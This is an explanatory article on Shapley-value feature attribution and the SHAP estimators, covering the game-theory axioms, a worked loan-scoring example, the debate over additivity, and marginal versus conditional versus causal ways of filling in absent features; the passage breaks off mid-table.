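# Shapley-value feature attribution and the SHAP estimators

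## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Shapley-value feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. Each input gets a number, positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics about how people who earn something together might share it. The best-known version is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* as a common measure for models of every type.

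A predictive model here is a function that takes a row of facts and returns a number. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and repayment record and return a credit score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs fit past cases well. Each kind of fact is a feature, and $d$ is the number of features. The instance, $x$, is the row whose prediction we want to explain. A feature attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature, describing how much each mattered to the prediction for $x$.

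Some models come close to supplying such a list themselves. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$$

Suppose a linear model scores applicants, and income, in thousands, has a coefficient of 0.5. An applicant who earns 60,000 gets 30 points from income, whatever the rest of the application looks like, so the product $\beta_i x_i$ is a reasonable attribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this attribution implicitly compares the applicant with one whose income is zero. Few applicants earn nothing, and a comparison with the average is often more useful. If the average applicant earns 40,000, this applicant gets 10 more points from income than the average applicant does. Either comparison needs only one coefficient for income,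 because an extra thousand always adds half a point.

Tree ensembles have no such coefficient. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an instance (is income above 45,000? is debt below 10,000?) and returns the number at the end of the branch. An ensemble combines many trees. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, explained an ensemble of 2,000 trees that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The parameters of a tree ensemble are thresholds and end-of-branch numbers. An income threshold may sit below a debt test in one tree and below an age test in another, and crossing it may raise the output in one place and lower it in the other, so no single parameter gives the effect of income. An attribution has to come from how the output changes as the inputs change.

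Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how far the prediction moves can miss features that matter. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives a small example, a model with two inputs that returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the output certain to be 1, so each scores zero, although together they account for the whole output. Considering every subset of the features solves this problem because it includes the case where both inputs are hidden.

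### The Shapley value

A coalition is a subset $S$ of the features, treated as present while the rest are treated as absent. The value function $v(S)$ assigns a number to each coalition, usually the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. The features and the value function together define a game in which the features are the players. The value function equals the base value, usually the model's average output, when no features are present, and the prediction when all of them are.

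When a feature joins a coalition, the change in $v$ is its marginal contribution. This depends on who is already there: in the model with two inputs, whichever arrives first settles the answer and the latecomer adds nothing. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Line the features up in some order, add them one by one, and write down what feature $i$ contributes on arrival. Do the same for every possible order and take the mean:

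$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{r}\Big[v(P_i^r\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^r)\Big]$$

Here $r$ runs over all $d!$ orders, and $P_i^r$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $r$. For the two inputs, the base value is 3/4, since three of the four input pairs give 1. Whichever input comes first adds 1/4 and the other adds 0, so each input's average over the two orders is 1/8.

Many orders repeat the same comparison. If $S$ is the set that precedes $i$, its members can stand in any of $|S|!$ arrangements and the features after $i$ in any of $(d-|S|-1)!$, with no effect on what $i$ contributes. Collecting these duplicates gives the subset form, where $N$ is the set of all features:

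$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

The two formulas always give the same result, but the second has far fewer terms. With ten features, there are 3,628,800 orders but only 512 coalitions that a given feature can join. Each coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/d$, split equally among the coalitions of that size, so each very small or very large coalition has more weight than each medium-sized one.

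Within any single order, the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value, so their averages over orders do too. The base value plus all the attributions therefore equals the prediction, a property called local accuracy, or efficiency in game theory. The Shapley value is the only way of sharing that satisfies this and a few other axioms.

### The loan example

A bank's model scores loan applications, and one applicant gets 70. The features are income (I), debt (D) and credit history (A). Suppose somebody has already settled what the model's output is for each coalition:

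| Coalition | none | I | D | A | I, D | I, A | D, A | I, D, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 40 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 56 | 65 | 35 | 70 |

The base value is 40, so there are 30 points to divide. Three features have six orders:

| Order | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, A | 20 | −4 | 14 |
| I, A, D | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| D, I, A | 26 | −10 | 14 |
| D, A, I | 35 | −10 | 5 |
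| A, I, D | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| A, D, I | 35 | −10 | 5 |
| Average | 26 | −4 | 8 |

In the top row, income arrives first and lifts the value from 40 to 60. Debt then lowers it to 56, and credit history takes it to 70. The averages are 26, −4 and 8, which sum to 30 as they must. The subset form gives the same 26 for income from four terms in place of six:

$$\tfrac13(60-40)+\tfrac16(56-30)+\tfrac16(65-45)+\tfrac13(70-35)=26$$

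Two simpler methods give totals that don't match the 30-point rise. Hiding one feature at a time from the full application gives 35 points for income, 5 for debt and 14 for credit history, a total of 54. Adding each feature alone to an empty application gives 20, −10 and 5, a total of 15. Debt appears to help this applicant under the first method and hurt them under the second.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived the Shapley value in a way that explains debt's −4. They split the value of each coalition into interactions, where a group's interaction is whatever it adds beyond the contributions of its smaller groups. Alone, income is worth 20, debt −10 and credit history 5. Income and debt together raise the value 16 points above the base, rather than the 10 that their separate effects add up to, so their interaction is 6. The other two pairs have no interaction. All three features together add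 a further 9. Each feature gets an equal share of every interaction it is part of, so debt gets −10 + 3 + 3 = −4.

So −4 combines debt's effect alone with its share of two joint effects. A reader who sees only the −4 cannot tell whether debt subtracts 4 points in every combination, and would not learn that it adds 5 points when income and credit history are already present.

### From cooperative games to SHAP

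The economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in a research memorandum in 1951 and published it in 1953. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In one of his examples, a landlord owns a cornfield, the peasants own no land, and neither side can grow anything alone. If the landlord arrives after $k-1$ peasants, he adds the whole crop that $k-1$ labourers can raise. His value is the average of that crop over all his possible positions in the order of arrival.

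Statisticians arrived at the same averaging independently. They wanted to measure how much each predictor in a linear regression matters when the predictors are correlated. The usual measure is $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains, but the amount a predictor adds to $R^2$ depends on which others are already in the regression. In 1987 Kruskal proposed averaging relative importance over all orders of the predictors. Grömping's 2007 review, *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, traces the version whose shares add up to $R^2$ to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. It notes that Kruskal publicised their idea but mainly recommended a variant whose shares do not add up to the total. Pintér's *Regression games* recounts that Chevan and Sutherland used Shapley's rule to divide up $R^2$ in 1991 without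 recognising it. Stufken pointed out the connection a year later. Lipovetsky and Conklin then arrived at the method from game theory in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001), unaware of the earlier papers, according to Pintér.

In this regression work, a predictor with a coefficient of zero could still receive credit, a problem that SHAP inherited. Suppose an outcome depends on only the first of two predictors, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Grömping's formula gives the second predictor one eighth of the explained variance, because it averages the quarter that predictor explains when entered first and the nothing it explains when entered last. She thought it reasonable to require a share of zero if the aim is prediction, but found that requirement much less convincing if the analyst is asking about causes, since the second predictor may influence the outcome through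 the first.

Earlier work concerned how well a model fits a whole dataset, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley value to single predictions. Their 2009 method retrained the classifier on every subset of features. Their 2010 method kept one trained classifier and averaged its output over substitute values for the absent features, using random sampling to reduce computation. In 2016 Datta, Sen and Zick proposed Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework for auditing automated decisions that included a nearly identical sampling method.

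Lundberg and Lee's contribution in 2017 was to put these methods in one frame with others that had nothing visibly to do with game theory. They treated the explanation as a small model in its own right. An additive feature attribution method, in their definition, is one whose explanation model has the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i z'_i$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. (They allow the $z'_i$ to stand for groups of raw inputs too, such as patches of an image.) They fitted six existing methods into this form. Three already used Shapley's formula: Lipovetsky and Conklin's regression values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method and Quantitative Input Influence. The regression values needed some recasting, because Lundberg and Lee describe them as differences between predictions for one instance, whereas the original method divided $R^2$. The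 other three were LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near the instance; DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input backwards through a neural network; and layer-wise relevance propagation, an earlier relative of DeepLIFT that amounts to setting every reference activation to zero.

For the loan example, the explanation model is $g = 40 + 26z'_I - 4z'_D + 8z'_A$. It matches the game exactly for the empty coalition (40) and the full one (70), but differs from it for all six coalitions in between, because a sum of one term per feature cannot represent interactions between features. For income alone, the model gives 66 where the game has 60, and for debt with credit history it gives 44 where the game has 35.

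Any list of numbers with an offset belongs to the class, so membership is a weak condition. The unification matters because, once the game is fixed, only the Shapley values have this form and also satisfy three properties, including local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method in the class that computes something else must violate at least one of the three. They used the name "SHAP values" for the Shapley values of a game built from the model's expected output.

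Their framework also recovers the attribution for linear models. If substitute values for absent features are drawn from the data without regard to the features present, then adding feature $i$ to any coalition changes the expected output by $\beta_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. The average over orders is therefore the same amount, which is the comparison with the average applicant. The base value is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee give it as the model's intercept, which is right only when the feature terms average out to zero, for instance when every feature has mean zero.

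### The game and the estimator

The loan example supplied all eight coalition values, which a real model does not provide. Chen and colleagues illustrate Shapley's rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work, where $v(S)$ could at least be observed. A credit model that takes three inputs has no output for "debt only", so somebody has to choose what replaces the missing income and credit history, for instance an average applicant's values, or values from other applicants with similar debts. This way of removing features defines the game. An estimator then computes or approximates the game's Shapley values, and the choice of estimator matters because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature, from 8 for three features to more than a billion for thirty. Chen and colleagues treat the two choices as separate and sort 24 published algorithms by both.

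SHAP values for the same prediction can therefore differ for two unrelated reasons, incomplete averaging over orders and a different choice of stand-in for missing features. Suppose one analyst averages only two of the six orders in the loan example, I-D-A and A-D-I. She gets 27.5 for income, −7 for debt and 9.5 for credit history. These still sum to 30, so the total does not reveal the error, but including the other four orders would correct the values to 26, −4 and 8. Her colleague uses all six orders but a different stand-in for the missing features, under which debt alone gives 35 instead of 30 and the other seven values stay the same. He gets about 25.2, −2.3 and 7.2. More computation would not bring his figures to 26, −4 and 8, because they are already the exact Shapley values of a different game.

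## The axioms and what the uniqueness theorem proves

A sharing rule takes any game and returns a number for each player. Shapley wrote down conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. The machine learning literature usually lists four axioms. In the formulas below, $\phi_i(v)$ is the share a rule gives feature $i$ in the game $v$.

Efficiency is the property already introduced as local accuracy:

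$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$$

Under symmetry, two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same share:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})\ \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$$

The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the value of any coalition:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)\ \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(v)=0$$

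This axiom applies to fewer features than it seems to, because it excludes any feature that contributes to even one coalition. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that, under one common measure of importance across a dataset, a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of all the other features.

Additivity concerns two games with the same players. If $v+w$ is the game in which each coalition's value is the sum of its values in $v$ and $w$, then

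$$\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$$

If a bank adds a default-risk score to a fraud-risk score, additivity means that income's attribution for the total equals the sum of its attributions for the two scores.

### How the axioms force a single answer

The proof breaks a game into simple ones called unanimity games. In the unanimity game $u_T$ on a group $T$, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of $T$ and 0 otherwise. Once we subtract the base value from every coalition's value, any game is a sum of these games, each multiplied by a coefficient $c_T$.

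We can find the coefficients by working up from the smallest groups. Each $c_T$ is what remains of $T$'s value after subtracting the coefficients of all the smaller groups inside it, so there is no choice at any step. The coefficients are the interactions from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation, so the loan game is

$$v-40=20\,u_I-10\,u_D+5\,u_A+6\,u_{ID}+9\,u_{IDA}$$

Now take the term $6u_{ID}$ as a game of its own. Credit history makes no difference in it, so by the dummy axiom it gets zero. Income and debt are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares. By efficiency the shares add up to 6, so income and debt get 3 each. The same reasoning divides any term $c_T u_T$ equally among the members of $T$, whether the coefficient is positive or negative. Additivity then adds up the columns:

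| Term | Points | Income | Debt | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Debt | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Credit history | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Income and debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| All three | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 30 | 26 | −4 | 8 |

In general,

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

This shows that at most one rule satisfies the four axioms. The average over orders satisfies them all. Within any one order, the contributions add up to the total (efficiency), a dummy contributes nothing (dummy), and the contributions in a sum of games are the sums of the contributions in each game (additivity). Averaging over all the orders preserves these properties and adds symmetry.

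### Rules that break one axiom

None of the four axioms is redundant. Each of the other rules in this table satisfies three of them:

| Rule | Income | Debt | Credit history | Sum | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 26 | −4 | 8 | 30 | none |
| Banzhaf value | 25.25 | −4.75 | 7.25 | 27.75 | efficiency |
| Single order I, D, A | 20 | −4 | 14 | 30 | symmetry |
| Equal split among all features | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | dummy |
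| Equal split among non-dummy features | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | additivity |

The Banzhaf value, better known as a measure of voting power, gives equal weight to every coalition a feature can join. Income can join four, so its value is $(20+26+20+35)/4=25.25$. The three features' values add up to 27.75, which is 2.25 points short of the total of 30. The shortfall comes from the three-way term, whose 9 points go to whichever feature completes the trio. Exactly one feature does so in any order, but the Banzhaf value gives each a probability of 1/4. Those probabilities add up to 3/4, so the rule distributes only 6.75 of the 9 points. Weber makes a related objection for voting games in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, arguing that the Banzhaf value attributes incompatible beliefs about how coalitions form to different players. Multiplying all three values by 30/27.75 would restore the total,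 but the multiplier differs from game to game, so the rescaled rule is not additive.

The two equal splits differ only when a feature has no effect. Suppose the application also includes a phone number that the model ignores. Splitting among all four features gives the phone number 7.5 points, whereas splitting among the non-dummy features gives it zero and the other three 10 each. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, use the non-dummy version to show what additivity contributes. (Their printed formula divides by the number of dummy features, evidently a slip.) Applying their rule separately to the five terms of the loan game and adding the results gives the Shapley values, 26, −4 and 8, whereas applying it to the whole game at once gives 10 for each feature.

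### Monotonicity in place of additivity

In 1985 Young proved that the Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition called strong monotonicity. If a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as it does in another, its share in the first game must be at least as large:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\ \ge\ w(S\cup\{i\})-w(S)\ \text{ for all } S\quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi_i(v)\ge\phi_i(w)$$

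If the feature's marginal contributions are the same in both games, the condition applies in both directions, so its shares must be equal. A feature's share can therefore depend only on its own marginal contributions. The dummy axiom follows. A dummy's marginal contributions are all zero, as they would be in a game where every coalition is worth zero. In that game, efficiency and symmetry give every feature a share of zero, so the dummy's share must be zero in the original game too.

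We can get debt's −4 from Young's conditions without adding up the shares from separate games. A unanimity term affects a feature's contributions only if the feature belongs to the group, so adding or removing other terms leaves its share alone. We build up the loan game one term at a time:

1. Start with only the three-way term of 9. The features are interchangeable and get 3 each.
2. Add the 6 points for income and debt together. Credit history's contributions have not changed, so it keeps its 3. Income and debt are still interchangeable and share the other 12 points, 6 each.
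3. Add debt's own −10, which brings the total down to 5. Income keeps its 6 and credit history its 3, so debt must get −4.
4. Add income's 20 and credit history's 5. Neither term affects debt's contributions, so debt stays at −4.

The same argument, extended to any number of terms, proves the theorem for all games.

### Lundberg and Lee's three properties

Lundberg and Lee based their SHAP theorem on Young's. Besides local accuracy, they required consistency, which is Young's strong monotonicity applied to models. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the feature's attribution must not fall. They also required missingness, which assigns zero attribution to any feature the instance lacks, for example because a measurement failed.

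| Shapley | Young | Lundberg and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Efficiency | Local accuracy |
| Symmetry | Symmetry | Omitted as redundant |
| Dummy and additivity | Strong monotonicity | Consistency |
| – | – | Missingness |

Missingness is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom, which concerns features that are present in the instance but have no effect on the output. Missingness applies only to absent features, so it has no bearing on the attributions when an instance has a value for every feature, as a complete row of a table does. Lundberg and Lee needed it because their definition also covers instances with some features absent.

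Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they thought consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it does not. The counterexample is a rule that removes features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in value. This rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but if two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, it gives 2 to the one it removes first and 1 to the other. Lundberg and Lee's proof that symmetry is redundant swaps two features at one step, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. They claim that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. That is false as stated, but it becomes true if symmetry is added to the list.

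Van Batenburg's thesis also corrects Lundberg and Lee's printed formula, which takes its weight from the size of the coalition before the feature joins but applies it to the coalition that already includes the feature. When every feature is present, the formula includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined. In an example with one of three features missing, the printed formula returns attributions that sum to 1, although the prediction is 2 above the base value.

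In the other repair, Van Batenburg applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present. Suppose instead that symmetry covered every feature, and that an instance lacks one of two features that would contribute equally to any coalition. Missingness gives the absent feature zero, symmetry gives the present feature zero as well, and no attribution is left to account for the prediction. The proof turns each model into a game among the present features and applies Young's theorem.

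These corrections do not change SHAP values, since the Shapley value is already symmetric, but the faulty statement is still in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, states the theorem with the three properties but without symmetry.

### The dispute over additivity

Symmetry and the dummy axiom are easy to accept as conditions of fairness. Additivity is harder to justify, because it relates shares in games that may have nothing to do with one another. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 game theory textbook, which calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

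Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity suits additive models. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value reflects each feature's coefficient, while their equal split gives the same share to every feature that has any effect. But they argue that for non-additive models, the Shapley value can be as uninformative as the equal split is for a linear model, and that it also gives every feature the same share in some models that multiply their inputs.

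Tree ensembles provide the strongest argument for the additivity axiom. A boosted ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, and Kumar and colleagues note that, when a coalition's value is an expected output, the games for two models add up to the game for their sum. Additivity then makes each feature's attribution in the ensemble the sum of its attributions in the trees. Suppose one tree uses only income and raises the output by 10, while another uses only debt and lowers it by 4. The Shapley value gives income 10 and debt −4 in the combined model. The equal split gives them 3 each, even though it gives income 10 and debt −4 when applied to the trees separately. This argument applies only to the summed output, because if a classifier converts that sum into a probability, the probability is no longer a sum over trees.

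Rejecting additivity is also not enough to avoid the Shapley value, because Young's theorem doesn't assume additivity. Anyone who prefers the equal split has to reject strong monotonicity as well. Suppose that income's own effect in the loan example rises from 20 to 50 points and nothing else changes. The total is now 60, so the equal split raises debt's share from 10 to 20, although debt contributes the same amount to every coalition as before. That is a serious fault in an explanation of what debt did, so strong monotonicity is a better argument for the Shapley value than additivity is.

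Another line of criticism uses games in which a coalition is worth only as much as its most valuable member. Fryer and colleagues proposed such a "taxicab" payoff in 2021. If three features are worth 6, 12 and 30 on their own, their Shapley values are 2, 5 and 23. The two weaker features get 7 of the 30 points between them, but they add nothing once the strongest is present, so an analyst choosing which features to keep could drop both without loss.

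Jialai She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, uses the taxicab game to argue for changing the scale on which contributions add up. The proposed method learns an increasing function $T$ together with a value $\beta_j$ for each feature, so that for every coalition

$$T(v(S))\approx\sum_{j\in S}T(\beta_j)$$

Here $v$ is measured from the base value, and the analyst also limits how many features can have non-zero values. A high power works well as $T$ in the taxicab game. The tenth power of 30 is nearly ten thousand times that of 12, so the largest term makes up almost all of the sum, and the features can keep values close to 6, 12 and 30.

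In this proposal, "additivity" means that a coalition is worth the sum of its members' values, whereas Shapley's axiom is about adding games together and holds for the taxicab game as for any other. The proposal derives its stronger assumption by reading a regression as a statistical model with normally distributed errors. The regression fits one term per feature to the coalition values, and it recovers the exact Shapley values however badly the sum of those terms fits. Using Shapley values therefore does not commit anyone to the statistical model.

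In She's experiments on importance across a whole dataset, the method gave more stable attributions under different definitions of the payoff and correctly excluded irrelevant features, while standard Shapley values sometimes had the wrong rank or sign. However, the values no longer add up on the original scale, since 6, 12 and 30 sum to 48, not 30. For some games, no such transformation exists. In the loan example, debt lowers the score from 40 to 30 when it comes first but raises it from 65 to 70 when it comes last. An increasing function preserves both directions, but adding a fixed term for debt always moves a sum in the same direction.

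### A theorem about a given game

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a given game even if they hold only for the games we can build by adding and subtracting its subgames. In each subgame, only the members of one coalition can contribute. A critic therefore can't avoid the uniqueness result just by objecting that Shapley's axioms cover all games, including many that no model would produce.

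In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman question whether the axioms, which Shapley meant for players in a cooperative game, belong in statistics. They see no clear reason why a feature's importance should depend on every possible submodel, or why importances should add up to a total when features interact. The uniqueness proof doesn't resolve these objections because it assumes the axioms.

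*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a fixed value function among the uniqueness theorem's assumptions. The four axioms place no conditions on the model, the data or the replacement for an absent feature, so the Shapley values satisfy all four whichever replacement an analyst chooses.

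## Filling in absent features: marginal, conditional and causal versions

The axioms do not specify what should replace an absent feature. The main proposals differ on whether the substitute values should depend on the features that are present and, if so, whether that dependence should be based on correlation or on cause and effect.

A small example shows how the versions differ. A model takes two inputs and returns the first, so $f(x)=x_1$. The first input could be income and the second spending, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. For the instance $(1,1)$, the model predicts 1. Its average output is 0, so the two attributions must sum to 1.

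Three of the four coalition values are the same under every method below. With no features present the value is 0. With income present it is 1, whether or not spending is there too, because the model reads nothing else. The only open question is the value when spending alone is present. If we call it $a$, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=1-\tfrac{a}{2},\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac{a}{2}$$

### The versions side by side

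The simplest method uses one fixed row of substitute values, the baseline $x'$. If $\bar S$ stands for the absent features,

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

With a baseline of $(0,0)$, removing income sets it to zero, so $a=0$ and the attributions are $(1,0)$. Attributions depend heavily on the baseline, and zero often has no particular meaning. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. With an all-zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models make identical predictions. A baseline of average values removes the discrepancy, but it describes a person who is half male and half female.

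The marginal value function replaces the single baseline with many. It takes rows from the background data, overwrites the present features with the instance's values, and averages the model's outputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

With only spending present, income takes its values from the whole population and averages 0, so again $a=0$ and the attributions are $(1,0)$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that this result equals the average of the baseline attributions over all the background rows.

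Because the absent features all come from the same row, they keep their correlations with one another and lose only their correlations with the present features. Quantitative Input Influence draws each absent feature separately, which also removes the correlations among them. This can change even the base value. Suppose two features are both 1 in half the rows and both 0 in the rest, and the model outputs their product. The base value is 0.5 if we draw whole rows but 0.25 if we draw each feature separately.

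The conditional value function averages only over cases that match the present features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

People whose spending is 1 have an average income of 0.8, so $a=0.8$ and the attributions are $(0.6,0.4)$. Spending gets 0.4 even though the model doesn't use it, because it carries information about income. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way, but in practice they approximated them with marginal values, assuming the features were independent. With independent features, the two functions are the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that they otherwise always give different Shapley values, which is too strong. For the model $f(x)=x_1+x_2$, both give $(1,1)$ at this instance, whatever the correlation.

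A causal value function uses the do-operator from Judea Pearl's work on causality, which describes setting a feature from outside instead of observing it:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

Setting a feature changes the features it causes but not the features that cause it. If income drives spending, making someone spend more does not raise their income, so $a=0$ and the attributions are $(1,0)$. If $x_2$ instead causes income, as education might, and nothing else links the two, raising $x_2$ raises income, so $a=0.8$ and the attributions are $(0.6,0.4)$. If a hidden factor drives both features, changing one has no effect on the other, and $a$ is 0 again.

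*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye et al., 2019) proposes a method that keeps the conditional game but restricts the orders in which features can be added. If $x_2$ must come before $x_1$, only one order remains, in which $x_2$ adds 0.8 and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.2.

| Version | Value with only $x_2$ present | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 0 | 1 | 0 |
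| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric, $x_2$ first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The term "interventional" is ambiguous. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the marginal version, while *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for the causal one. Both versions involve an intervention, on the model's input in the marginal version and on something in the world in the causal version.

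### True to the model or true to the data

The main argument for marginal values rests on that difference. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's actual income from the number in the program's income field. The two normally agree, but we can change the field without changing the person. Typing a new number into the spending field has no effect on the income field, however income and spending are related in real life. If $Y$ is the program's output, then

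$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

which is the marginal value function. It requires only one piece of causal knowledge, that the inputs cause the output. On this argument, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right quantity all along, and a more accurate estimate of the conditional expectation makes the explanation worse.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue for conditional values in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They read "known" differently and want $v(S)$ to stand for the prediction when we know only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation estimates that prediction with the smallest expected squared error. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a further argument, that conditioning is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.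 This is a good reason to condition if we want to know what a feature reveals, but it doesn't count against Janzing and colleagues, because they are asking what happens when an input changes.

Giving 0.4 to an unused feature doesn't violate the dummy axiom here, because spending changes the conditional value function. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the axioms as conditions on the model. Their dummy axiom gives zero to any feature the model ignores. Their monotonicity axiom requires that if a model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature never lowers its attribution. Baseline Shapley values are the only method that satisfies these axioms together with linearity, symmetry, invariance to units of measurement and some technical conditions. The theorem doesn't help an analyst choose the baseline, but Sundararajan and Najmi regard the freedom to choose as useful.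 For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age would give age an attribution of zero and divide the whole attribution among features the applicant can change.

Conditional values can fail the monotonicity axiom badly. One of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples uses the model $f=100x+y$ and three equally likely data rows, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The attribution to $y$ is about 16.1 for the row $(1,0)$ but about −7.9 for the row $(1,1)$, although raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output. In these data $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so the attribution to $y$ in the row $(1,0)$ includes the effect of knowing that $x$ is high.

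Their claim that conditional values also violate linearity is less convincing. They explain one function with only $y$ as a player, another with only $x$, and the sum of the two with both. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets about 11.25 from the first function, 2 from the second and 13.25 from the sum, as additivity requires.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the application. A person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did, so the explanation should use marginal values, which are "true to the model". Conditional values, which are "true to the data", suit a biologist who is looking for genes that affect a drug's success and cares little about any particular model.

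They tested the first claim on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal attribution is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average, and setting the feature to its average changes the output by that amount. The experiment also changed each feature in isolation, whereas an applicant who pays off a debt or takes a new job may change several features at once.

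For the second claim, they took gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Marginal attributions were also spread over correlated genes when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over such genes.

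The phrase "true to the data" overstates what conditional values show. They average the model's output, so they reflect the data only as well as the model does. They can also credit a gene that has no effect on the drug but is correlated with one that does.

### Inputs that could not occur

When only spending is present, the marginal method combines a spending of 1 with incomes from the whole population. About one in six of those incomes is below −1, but among people whose spending is 1, only about one in 740 has an income that low. In other datasets, some combinations are impossible. In the census data that Frye and colleagues use in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, marginal sampling can pair the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband". Kumar and colleagues describe a model whose third input is the product of the first two, so almost any random draw for the third input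 gives an impossible row.

The model's outputs for such rows are extrapolations, and they can decide the explanation. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies of each other. The three models in this table then make the same prediction for every real case:

| Model | Marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ | Conditional attributions at $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
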